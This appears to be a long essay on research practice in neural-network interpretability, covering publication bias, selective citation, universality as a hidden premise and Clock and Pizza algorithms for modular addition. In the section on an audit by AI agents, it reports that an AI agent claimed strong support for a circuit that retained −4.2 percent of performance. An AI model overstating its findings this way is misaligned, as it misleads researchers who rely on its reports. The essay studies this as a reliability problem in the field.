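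Estimates from other sciences are a poor substitute. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) calculates a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, this is 92 percent minus 36 percent, or 56 points. Chauhan's rough figures for drug discovery and cancer biology are 60 and 35 points, and there is no figure for interpretability. The gap also differs from k because it would exist even if researchers published everything, as long as some positive results were wrong.

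### The charge of cherry-picking

In 2023, Stephen Casper accused early circuits work, including *Zoom In*, of cherry-picking. A large network has a huge number of neurons and connections, and even more small groups of them that someone could pick out as a circuit. Casper objected that Olah and colleagues presented a few groups that looked coherent without correcting for how many they could have chosen from. Casper made a similar complaint about the pictures researchers use to show what neurons respond to, since the published ones are much easier to describe than typical ones.

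Searching many candidates produces impressive examples by chance. If a researcher tests 1,000 neurons for a connection that none of them has, and accepts anything that would arise by chance 5 percent of the time, about 50 will pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant activity. The paper reports a similar demonstration in which BERT, an early language model from Google, was given random weights and run on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal activity correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, although the network had learned nothing. The usual corrections for multiple tests should remove these weak correlations. But a simple classifier trained on the same activity also did better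 than chance, so the paper recommends comparing every result with one from a randomised network.

Olah and colleagues answered part of Casper's objection in advance. They argued that a claim about a small circuit is easy to falsify, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. If researchers confirm a candidate with new tests, the number of other candidates they passed over matters much less. Casper accepts that the work on curve detectors left little doubt about how the detectors function, but he considers curve detection too simple a task to show that the methods work in general.

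Measuring universality also requires knowing how many candidate features researchers checked. New tests can confirm that curve detectors exist in four networks, but they can't show how many other features researchers looked for in those networks and didn't find. Olah and colleagues report that a couple of low-level features recurred but don't say how many they checked, so nobody can calculate a recurrence rate from their examples.

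Casper extends the criticism to the choice of tasks. A well-known 2022 study explained how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands something to someone. The proposed circuit picks out the name that hasn't been repeated. Casper wrote a passage with three names in which the correct answer was a repeated name, and GPT-2 Small still completed it correctly, so the circuit explains only part of this ability. Casper adds that researchers don't explain in such papers how they chose the task. If they had tried several and reported the one with the clearest circuit, readers wouldn't know.

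### An audit by AI agents

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, checked whether interpretability research holds up when someone runs the code as well as reading the paper. They built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Code, and applied it to 30 projects:

- ten attempts by an AI research agent to replicate known results, such as induction heads
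- ten studies by an AI research agent of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm
- ten projects by human researchers, including Gurnee and colleagues' study of universal neurons

The agents worked through a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code runs and whether the finding holds in a new model. They did this three times for each project, and Bai and colleagues counted an item as passed only if it passed every time. Three authors also went through the checklist by hand, one per project, and agreed with the agents on over 80 percent of judgements.

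The human projects passed 78.9 percent of items on average, the AI replications 75.0 percent and the AI studies of open questions 75.7 percent. Over 90 percent of projects failed at least one item on reproducibility, often because some of the code wouldn't run. In 80 percent of projects, including all 20 written by AI and four of the ten written by humans, the main results lacked properly explained error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests. Without these, readers can't tell whether a difference between two models is larger than the variation between two runs on the same model.

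The AI-written projects all passed the items on generalisation. Only human projects failed any, partly because human researchers often write demonstration code for one architecture. But these items are easy to pass. A finding counts as general if the agents can confirm it with a single example in a new model, and they get up to three tries at finding a suitable model or dataset. If each try used a different model, a finding that holds in half of all models would pass a single run 88 percent of the time and all three independent runs 67 percent of the time. Sometimes the agents checked only something broad, such as whether early layers had the same function in the new model, which the human experts considered insufficient. Bai and colleagues warn that a pass doesn't guarantee that a result transfers.

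The 30 projects aren't a random sample, and AI agents wrote two thirds of them for the study, so the pass rates don't describe the published literature. In one of the failures, Bai and colleagues asked an AI agent to test the known circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. The circuit it found retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, but the agent reported strong support for the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent may have remembered the published conclusion from its training data. If researchers use such agents to look for known circuits in new models, the same error would make circuits appear to recur when they don't.

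### Replications that nobody publishes

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have little incentive to check one another's work, because checking takes time and brings less prestige than a new result. When they do check something, they often report the result in a forum comment, a Twitter thread or a private message, where others can't easily find it. For example, someone retested the circuit for the Mary and John sentences with a different method and reported in a comment on the forum LessWrong that the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect.

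A researcher who rewrote earlier interpretability experiments from scratch described the work as slow and poorly rewarded, and did it mainly because it helped in building a software library. The researcher also suspects that many AI safety papers contain important, unnoticed bugs. Rerunning the original code is usually easier than rewriting it but less likely to reveal a mistake in the design. Neither kind of replication shows whether a finding holds in another model.

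Successful replications go unpublished too. One researcher repeated an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. The effect persisted after they removed one kind of insecure code from the training data, but they reported this only in a Twitter comment. These accounts suggest that many replications go unpublished, but not that failed ones are published less often than successful ones.

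### The citation history of a mixed result

Selection can continue after publication if later authors cite only part of a finding. An early paper on universality, *Convergent Learning* (2015), provides an example. Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and reached almost the same accuracy. They then matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same layer of another whose activations correlated best with its own. The share of neurons with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17 percent in the first layer and 37, 63, 92 and 75 percent in the next four.

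When a neuron has no match in the other network, that network might still have the same feature, spread over several neurons. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network. This worked fairly well in the first two layers, with an average of 4.7 and 2.5 neurons respectively. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of neurons, and the researchers didn't know why.

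They report in the abstract that networks learn some features reliably and others not. In the introduction, however, they describe the networks as sharing a core representation, with some rare features that only one of them learns. The paper itself was therefore already softening the result, since most neurons in the layers described had no match.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and cite the paper for finding that networks share small subspaces but not the individual directions within them. Other authors mention only the similarity. Bereska and Gavves list the paper among evidence that networks tend to converge on similar features, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites it as showing that similarity can extend to individual neurons. Olah and colleagues, probably with this paper in mind, credit earlier work on "convergent learning" with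 showing that different networks can develop highly correlated neurons. They warn that correlated neurons may represent different features but don't mention the neurons that had no match.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* cites Li and colleagues' paper, along with *Zoom In*, as a source of the universality hypothesis, although Li and colleagues had posed convergence as a question and got a mixed answer. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cites their paper more neutrally, as early work on whether networks learn similar representations.

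Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, survey the evidence for convergence without citing Li and colleagues. They begin with a different study from 2015, which showed that a network made from the first part of one image classifier and the last part of another still performed well. However, they do discuss counterexamples, and they leave open whether their alignment score between image and language models, which reaches 0.16 out of a possible 1, is strong or weak.

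The citations that mention only similarity are accurate, since some neurons did match closely. But someone who knew the 2015 paper only from those citations wouldn't guess that 92 percent of the neurons in one layer had no close match. Seven later works can't show how often authors cite mixed results selectively. To estimate that, researchers could take a set of mixed results, draw a random sample of the papers that cite them and classify each citation.

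A summary can also be stronger than the original claim. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* says that the SAE comparisons by Lan, Torr and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues revealed a high degree of similarity across models, but Lan, Torr and colleagues claimed similarity only for parts of the feature spaces.

### Negative results that do get published

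Many negative results are published, including Gurnee and colleagues' low count of universal neurons and Chughtai and colleagues' evidence against strong universality. Gurnee and colleagues also cite two earlier negative results, quoting *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) as finding "very low similarity" between networks with different starting weights, and *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) as finding that networks "do not converge to a unique basis".

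More recently, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reported that language models were less alike after training than before it, with an average similarity of 0.612 when trained and 0.864 with random weights. These are only whole-layer scores, but a field biased towards universality would hardly welcome this result.

Later papers also cite such findings. *A Practical Review* calls the evidence on circuits mixed and names two studies in which networks trained on the same task developed different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes several differences researchers had found in networks trained on modular addition and group operations, even though it argues for a universal algorithm.

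A surprising difference may even be easier to publish than a match. If two networks solve the same addition problem by different methods, researchers can describe both methods and have an interesting paper. A researcher who looks for a known latent in another model and fails to find it has much less to report, because the SAE or the matching rule could have caused the failure. Reviewers can ask for proof that the method would have found the latent if it were there, and few people will do that work for an unexciting result.

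We therefore can't judge k from the number of well-known negative results, which can exist even when k is high. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers publish 20 percent of the matches they find, 60 percent of surprising failures to match and 2 percent of routine failures. If five of every 100 failures are surprising, researchers publish three surprising failures and about two routine ones. That is about 5 percent of all failures, so k is about 4. Most of the published failures are surprising ones that attract attention, so a reader could easily conclude that researchers report their failures freely.

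### Preregistration and a shared record

In preregistration, researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that studies of how AI models behave should be preregistered, because trying another prompt or model takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to a number seen earlier. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. A researcher could therefore select three models that agree and report an effect that appears to hold across model families, and someone comparing features could do the same.

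Researchers using Vaccaro's template record exact model versions, the planned analysis and a history of pilot tests, including the models they tried. For a study of universality, they could also register the set of features and the matching rule.

However, preregistration is easier to get around here than in a clinical trial, where the data don't exist yet when researchers register. Anyone can run a comparison on two open models and register it the next day, and the template relies on researchers to disclose such tests. Registered predictions would be more convincing if they were about a model that nobody outside its developer can access yet. Preregistration also suits planned tests better than exploration, which makes up much of interpretability research. And it doesn't make anyone publish, as the missing results in the economists' registry show.

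Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose a platform where researchers could post negative results, partial results, replications and criticism at any time. Contributors would get credit, and others could continue abandoned projects. Users could also link a claim to the experiment or chart it depends on, and people following the claim would get a warning if that evidence turned out to be wrong. Such links might reduce selective citation, since a link to Li and colleagues' chart of neuron matches would show readers the low correlations along with the high ones.

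The platform has no user base yet, and Lan, Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that it needs one. They may use surveys and workshops to test whether researchers would take part. Even a busy platform wouldn't reveal k, because researchers would still choose what to post and might prefer surprising failures to routine ones. The proposal also lets users vote on posts and hide unpopular ones, which could again favour interesting results. The platform would be more useful for measuring k if researchers also listed their comparisons there before running them.

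## Universality as an unstated premise

Researchers rely on universality when they study a single network and draw a conclusion about networks in general. This premise is easy to overlook because their argument sounds reasonable without it.

### From one circuit to all language models

The circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for the sentences about Mary and John is an example. The argument below doesn't come from any particular paper.

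1. When researchers alter certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small, its answers change as the proposed circuit predicts.
2. Therefore, GPT-2 Small completes these sentences by using this circuit.
3. Other language models that can complete such sentences use the same circuit.
4. Therefore, language models complete such sentences by using this circuit.

A shorter version would skip step 3 and go straight from "this circuit exists in GPT-2" to "language models do the task this way." Step 3 is the universality assumption. It concerns only one task, so it could be true even if most features and circuits differ between models. Step 2 also needs assumptions, such as that no other part of the network contributes much, but they are all about GPT-2 Small.

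To find out whether a conclusion depends on universality, we can delete step 3 and check whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion.

| Conclusion | Without step 3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small uses this circuit for these sentences | Supported |
| A language model can learn to do the task this way | Supported, since one example is enough |
| GPT-2 Small uses this circuit for passages with three names | Needs evidence from other passages, but not from other models |
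| GPT-2 Medium uses this circuit | Unsupported |
| Language models in general use this circuit | Unsupported |

An unsupported conclusion may still be true. Researchers can state step 3 explicitly, as Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt did when they assumed that their results on Llama would be indicative for Claude. Readers then know which conclusions to give up if the assumption is wrong.

### Which research depends on universality

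In 2020, Olah and colleagues thought that losing universality would change which interpretability studies are worth doing, but would not be "completely fatal" to their line of research, whereas losing their claims about features and circuits would be. They compared this to a world in which every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins. Biologists there might study the cells of a few important species and give up on cells in general. Interpretability researchers would likewise have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society, and hope that developers stop replacing them every year.

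If universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. Olah and colleagues also allowed for the possibility that only some lessons carry over between models and researchers have to learn the rest from scratch.

Chughtai and colleagues argued that findings from very small models, which researchers often analyse by hand, will transfer to the models people use if universality holds. If it doesn't, studies of small models may still reveal some general principles, but much of the work on their details would have been wasted, and the field should shift its effort to automated methods that work directly on the models of interest.

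How much universality matters therefore depends on the model being studied. A good description of a widely used model is valuable even if no other model resembles it. Few people need to know how GPT-2 Small works for its own sake, so a study of it is useful mainly for what it reveals about other models or about interpretability methods.

### Auxiliary hypotheses

An auxiliary hypothesis is a premise, other than the claim under test, needed to get from the evidence to the conclusion. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists can never test a hypothesis without such premises. In one of his examples, F. E. Neumann had proposed that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to its plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that a certain arrangement of beams should then produce alternating light and dark bands. No bands appeared, and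 Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposal was compatible with the result if intensity depended on potential energy instead. The experiment showed that at least one of the assumptions was false, but not which one.

Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, set out the logic as follows, where T is the theory, each A is an auxiliary hypothesis and O is the predicted observation:

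If T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then O.

Not O.

Therefore, not T, or not A₁, or not A₂, or … or not Aₙ.

Suppose researchers test universality by looking for a GPT-2 circuit in Llama. Here T is universality, and the auxiliary hypotheses are that the original description of the circuit was correct, that the search method works on Llama, and that the matching rule would identify the circuit there. If the researchers don't find the circuit, universality or any of the auxiliary hypotheses could be wrong. In the argument about Mary and John, by contrast, the claim of interest is about how language models complete the sentences, and universality is one of the auxiliary hypotheses.

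Duhem also distinguished between testing a theory and applying it. Someone who wants to light a bulb may measure a battery's voltage, which relies on electrical theory but doesn't test it. Duhem saw nothing illogical in this. Using Llama to learn about Claude applies universality in the same way. Such studies don't add support for universality, however many there are, because none could have shown it to be false. Moreover, electrical theory had passed many tests before anyone relied on it to light bulbs.

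The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos described how scientists respond to a failed prediction by keeping the central claims of their research programme, its "hard core", and changing the auxiliary hypotheses around them, its "protective belt" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). For example, when Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it, which led them to Neptune.

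Scientists could defend almost anything in this way, so Lakatos added a test. A series of changes is progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it leads to no new predictions or they keep failing. A prediction counts as new only if neither a rival theory nor common knowledge would have led people to expect it. His examples include the return of Halley's comet, which Halley predicted from Newton's theory more precisely than any rival theory could.

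Suppose researchers can't find a circuit in a small model and suggest that only models above a certain size develop it. This change to the universality claim is progressive if it correctly predicts which untested models have the circuit, but not if it only explains away the one failure. Olah and colleagues described a much more ambitious prediction, in which researchers find an unfamiliar feature in artificial networks and neuroscientists then discover it in animals. They said this would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a possible candidate. Curve detectors would not qualify, because neuroscientists already believed brains contain them.

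Universality may not belong to the hard core of interpretability research. Researchers test it and publish some of the failures, and Olah and colleagues thought their field could survive without it. Their claims about features and circuits are better candidates for the hard core. But a researcher who studies small models only to learn about large ones can't give up universality so easily.

### Bismuth and wax

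Even if auxiliary hypotheses are unavoidable, we still need to know when one network is enough to support a claim about many. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two arguments:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax melt at 91 °C.

The arguments have the same form, but only the first is any good. Norton's explanation is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. On this theory, facts about the subject matter, not logical form, justify a generalisation. These facts support only some generalisations. Sulfur is also an element, but it comes in several forms with different melting points, and we can't infer the shape of the next sample of bismuth from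 the fact that bismuth is an element.

According to Norton, such a fact justifies the inference whether or not the scientist is aware of it. Researchers who generalise from GPT-2 without mentioning universality may therefore be reasoning well, provided that the other models are like GPT-2 in the relevant way. But neither they nor their readers can tell how much risk they are taking. Norton advises identifying the fact that the inference depends on and gathering evidence about it, which turns a vague worry about whether one model is enough into a question that researchers can investigate.

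Evidence that one mechanism generalises may not apply to others. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every model they tested with more than one layer, which is a good reason to expect them in the next model of that kind, but not to expect the circuit for the Mary and John sentences. Even for one mechanism, some properties may generalise while others don't. In Trott's experiment, heads that attend to the previous token formed at similar times in different Pythia models but in different places, so studying one Pythia model helps predict when these heads will form in another but is little help in predicting where.

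Trott lists five ways a mechanism could be the same in two models. It could have the same function, occupy a similar position, develop at a similar point in training, interact similarly with other components, or correspond to a similar geometric arrangement of weights or activations. Step 3 of the argument about GPT-2 doesn't specify which. Trott regards a shared function as the minimum, and each of the others would need its own evidence.

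Norton points out that before Antoine Lavoisier and the rise of modern chemistry, chemists found it hard to know which properties would be the same in every sample of a substance. Their generalisations became much safer once they could tell elements and compounds from mixtures. Interpretability researchers have no comparable classification of models. Trott suggests that one sign of progress would be a typology, or family tree, that predicts which models share which mechanisms.

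### Sampling from an undefined population

Pollsters can generalise without assuming that everyone is alike, because they question a representative sample. Trott argues that interpretability researchers can't currently do the same, since nobody has defined the population of models they want to learn about.

Trott defines a model by its architecture, its starting weights and its training data. The population might then be every model that someone could train, only the models in use today, or only language models trained mostly on English. A sample that represents one of these populations may not represent the others. Researchers therefore find it hard to explain why they chose a particular model, or to say which other models their results should apply to.

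The available models aren't a representative sample of possible models, because organisations built them for particular research or commercial purposes. Trott compares this with cognitive science, where researchers have relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries to draw conclusions about human cognition.

Researchers can generalise from a sample if the things they are studying are known to be alike, as pieces of bismuth are, or if the sample is representative, as in polling. Someone who generalises from GPT-2 usually has neither justification, except for the few mechanisms that researchers have already checked in many models.

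### Four uses of universality

Researchers use the idea of universality in at least four ways:

- **As a hypothesis under test.** Wang and colleagues compared the latents of Pythia and Mamba to see how similar they were.
- **As a guide to search.** Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur in order to find important ones.
- **As a licence to generalise.** Ronge and colleagues studied Llama to assess claims about Claude.
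- **As a mark of a real finding.** Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that if the neurons taking part in a mechanism change from one model to another, a claim about a particular neuron describes an implementation detail. They want theories to describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same.

Olah and colleagues combined the first two uses from the beginning, because they meant their three claims as both statements about networks and advice on how to study them. There is nothing wrong with this. If the advice is bad, researchers will lose some time, but a false licence to generalise leads them to false conclusions. Combining the fourth use with the first causes a different problem.

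### How the reasoning becomes circular

Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on one model has 1,000 latents. Half are real features, meaning that they reflect something the model learned, and the other half are by-products of the autoencoder. Of the 500 real features, 300 have a counterpart in a second model, so the recurrence rate of real features is 60 percent. None of the by-products has a counterpart.

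The researchers don't know which latents are real, so they accept those that recur and dismiss the rest as by-products. All 300 latents they accept therefore recur, and they report this as evidence for universality. But they would have found a rate of 100 percent in any case. If only 30 of the 500 real features had counterparts, they would have accepted 30 latents, and all of those would have recurred too. Norton's theory rules out this reasoning because a fact can't justify an inference to itself.

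Recurrence can still be evidence that a feature is real. In this example, by-products never recur, so any latent that recurs must be real. But it is a mistake to treat a failure to recur as proof that a latent isn't real, because that already assumes real features are universal. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, some of the features they had built in often failed to reappear.

Researchers can avoid the circle by deciding which features are real without looking at a second model. For example, they could predict how altering a feature will change the first model's output, and accept the feature if the prediction is correct. Suppose 80 percent of real features pass this test, whether or not they recur, and 5 percent of by-products do. Then 240 real features that recur, 160 real features that don't and 25 by-products will pass. The measured recurrence rate is 240 out of 425, or 56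 percent, close to the true 60 percent. If only 30 real features had counterparts, the measured rate would be about 6 percent, again close to the true rate. Unlike the circular method, this one can produce evidence against universality.

The test must not favour features that recur. If it accepted 90 percent of the recurring features but only 45 percent of the other real ones, the measured rate of recurrence would rise to 70 percent. The studies of naming suggest that tests requiring a clear description may well have this problem.

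Biderman and colleagues recommend checking whether an explanation predicts behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, especially inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts a model might use instead. As an example of a finding that needed more than a plausible interpretation, they cite neurons that respond to a single class of image, which once looked like a promising way to understand networks. Later studies showed that such neurons can harm a network's performance and are a remnant of early training. Finding them in many networks might not have revealed this, because training could leave the same remnant in each one.

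Olah and colleagues avoided circular reasoning in their work on curve detectors because they established what the detectors do in one network before pointing to them in others.

### Whether papers state the premise

Biderman and colleagues report that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single point in its training. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a GPT-2 Small trained with another random seed. The claim about most studies is the judgement of experienced researchers, who don't support it with a count. We also can't tell from it how many of these studies generalise beyond the model they examined.

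Some premises are implicit in the design of a study. Researchers who average their results over several seeds treat the differences between seeds as noise, although these differences might be what needs explaining. Similarly, Biderman and colleagues note that most research on language models uses models trained mainly on English, yet presents its conclusions as being about language models in general. The linguist Emily Bender's remedy, known as the Bender Rule, is that researchers should always name the languages they studied. Researchers could also name the models they studied whenever they state a conclusion, which would add only a few words to a paper.

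Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also called *Position* for short, checked how ten interpretability papers handle the assumptions behind their causal claims. Examples are the assumptions that a circuit includes every pathway that contributes to a behaviour and that a sparse autoencoder finds the directions the network really uses. None of the papers had a section that set out these assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all. The six included the study of the Mary and John sentences, and the four included Bricken and colleagues' study of sparse autoencoders.

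Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately to cover several methods, and one person classified them, so they don't offer the results as an estimate for the whole field. Requiring a dedicated section is also a demanding standard, which they borrowed from economics. In a follow-up, two people classified 30 papers and again recorded no such sections, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which can't show whether the full paper contains one. They also agreed in only 57 percent of cases on how well the assumptions were disclosed.

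The audit concerns the causal assumptions needed to reach step 2, the claim that GPT-2 Small uses the circuit. Extending that claim to other models also requires universality. Authors who leave out causal assumptions may well leave out universality too, but the audit didn't check this. To check, someone could draw a random sample of studies that examine one model and record whether their titles, abstracts and conclusions refer to that model or to language models in general. They could then remove universality from each argument and count the conclusions that are no longer supported.

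### When the premise is acceptable

Olah and colleagues stated the premise of universality openly in 2020, and Chughtai and colleagues explained what would follow if it were false. The field can therefore answer the charge that it concealed the assumption, but readers of a later paper still need to know whether that paper's conclusions depend on it. If the paper omits the premise, it also omits the warnings that came with it in 2020.

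A broader defence is that every science has such premises. Doerig and colleagues call it uncontroversial that theories have core principles relatively isolated from direct tests. They apply this to research that uses artificial networks as models of the brain. Small changes to an image can fool these networks but not people, and some critics conclude that the networks have failed as models of vision. Doerig and colleagues respond that these errors show what future models need to improve.

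Interpretability researchers can similarly adopt universality as a working assumption before proving it, but this doesn't entitle them to treat it as established. Lakatos expected a protected claim to lead to successful new predictions, and chemists can check independently that samples of an element melt at the same temperature.

Many authors could also reply that they only make claims about one model. Trott accepts that a study meant only to describe a single case need not generalise, but argues that the field as a whole is looking for general principles. Readers can quickly check whether a paper keeps to its own model by removing the assumption of universality and seeing whether the conclusions still follow. Even if they do, later authors may cite the paper as a finding about language models in general, and so introduce the assumption after publication.

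Automated tools might make generalisation less important, since researchers could apply them to each new model instead of relying on results from an old one. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences they found. They would also have to assume that a tool tested on familiar models will work on unfamiliar ones. That assumption may be easier to check than universality, for example by testing whether the circuits the tool finds correctly predict the new model's behaviour.

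Finally, a weaker version of step 3 may be enough, in which other language models complete the sentences by the same general principles, though perhaps with different components. This would be weak universality as Chughtai and colleagues define it. Researchers could then conclude that language models share a general method for the task. They would know what to look for in a new model, but not which heads to examine or what would happen if they removed them.

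Biderman and colleagues cite some support for this weaker premise. One study followed circuits across model sizes and stages of training and found that the general mechanisms stayed the same, while the components involved changed considerably. But they also cite studies in which even the general mechanisms varied widely, which made the models behave differently in unusual cases. The weaker premise therefore also needs evidence for each kind of task. Where it fails, two models that agree on ordinary test sentences can still give different answers on untested ones.

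## How researchers respond when models differ

If researchers look for a known circuit in another network and don't find it, they can accept that the networks differ, doubt the measurement, argue that the networks are the same at a more abstract level, or limit the claim of universality to certain models or properties. Each response is sometimes right, but researchers can also use it to protect a favourite conclusion, so the evidence they give for it matters.

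### When each response is justified

Researchers can reasonably accept that two models differ if their test would have found the circuit had it been there. They can check this by running the test on a network already known to contain the circuit. They also need to search the second network widely enough, since the circuit might be in a different layer.

When a test fails to find a known circuit in another network, researchers need a specific reason to doubt the test, such as its also failing on the network where the circuit was discovered. General worries about the tools aren't enough, because they apply equally when the test does find the circuit.

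Two networks can follow the same steps with different components, so it often makes sense to compare them at a more abstract level. But a vague enough description makes any two networks with the same answers look alike. For example, "both networks add the numbers" is true of any two networks that get their sums right. A useful description rules out some ways of doing the task, and by Lakatos's test it should also lead to new predictions that come true.

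Researchers can justifiably narrow a claim, for instance to models above a certain size, if the new limits are precise enough to check on untested models. A limit such as "models similar to the first" is too vague to check.

### Adding on a clock

Researchers studying small networks that do modular addition, or clock arithmetic, have responded in several of these ways in turn. In modular addition, the count starts again at a number called the modulus. On an ordinary clock the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives two numbers and has to pick the answer, without explicit information that the numbers form a cycle.

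In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer (the standard design for language models) that had learned this task for a modulus of 113. It had arranged the numbers around a circle and was adding their angles. With a modulus of 12, the number t would sit at an angle of 30t degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The network gives each possible answer c a score:

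score(c) = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

Here the correct answer, 1, scores 1, but its neighbour, 2, scores nearly as high, at 0.87. The network can widen the gap with a second circle, on which each number is 150° further round than the last. On that circle, 1 again scores 1 but 2 scores −0.87, so the totals across both circles are 2 and 0. Each such circle has its own frequency, and Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks. They confirmed their account by removing parts of the network's activity and measuring the effect.

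### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock algorithm and asked whether networks always learn it. To add two angles α and β, a network has to multiply:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Attention makes this kind of multiplication possible. Zhong and colleagues trained a network with fixed, uniform attention, and it solved the task (with a modulus of 59) by a different method, which they named Pizza.

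A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is at (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line, or slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on.

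This method is weak when midpoints fall near the centre, where they are hard to tell apart. The midpoint between 0 and 1 is 0.97 from the centre, but the one between 10 and 3 is only 0.26 away. Opposite pairs such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 have their midpoint at the centre itself, although the answers for these two pairs are 8 and 10. A Pizza network's score is therefore the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the network needs several circles so that some can distinguish sums that others cannot. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks got 33 percent of sums right with a single circle and 91 percent with three.

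"The Clock and the Pizza" presents two measures for distinguishing the Clock and Pizza algorithms. The first measures how similarly small changes to each input affect the output, and it was 99 percent for the example Pizza network and 33 percent for the example Clock network. The second measures how little the network's confidence depends on the distance between the two inputs, and it was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. In networks trained with different mixtures of fixed and learned attention, the algorithm switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched.

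Zhong and colleagues accepted the difference and concluded that small changes in design can lead to different algorithms. They had good grounds, because the networks learned from the same data and, once the researchers isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its output, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

However, Zhong and colleagues left most of the networks out of their main charts. They wanted to study circular solutions, so they kept only networks whose arrangement of numbers passed a test of circularity. The pass rate was 34 percent for one-layer networks and 6 to 12 percent for networks with two to four layers. Many of the networks that failed still solved the task perfectly, with the numbers arranged along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues report this in an appendix and leave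 the analysis of these networks to future work. The test may be too strict, because it can fail a network with two equally strong circles if the analysis mixes the circles together. Even so, someone who saw only the main charts would think that circular solutions were typical.

### One abstract algorithm for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

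A neuron can help narrow down the answer if its response rises and falls in a regular wave. With a modulus of 91, a neuron whose wave repeats every 7 numbers responds most to numbers that leave one particular remainder when divided by 7. These numbers form a coset. If the modulus is prime, such as 59, the numbers can't be split evenly this way, but a neuron still responds most to those near the peaks of its wave. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Neurons with several different frequencies can together identify the correct answer, because only that answer is near a peak for all of them.

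The researchers first expected networks to use exact cosets whenever the modulus has factors, but the networks often learned only one frequency that fitted the modulus, alongside others that didn't. They found no meaningful difference between neurons with the two kinds of frequency and loosened the theory to cover both.

The revised theory fits the existing data and also makes a new prediction. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, with a modulus of 59, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of scoring the correct answer above every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. With a modulus of 590, six are enough. When they trained Clock, Pizza and simpler networks on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically. Earlier studies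 had already found that networks use few frequencies, but the rate of growth was new, so the revision passes Lakatos's test and is more than a rescue of the old theory.

One-layer networks that don't learn their own representation of the input numbers are an important exception, because they use every possible frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). The theory shows that a few frequencies are enough, but not why some networks use only a few and others use more. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know the reason.

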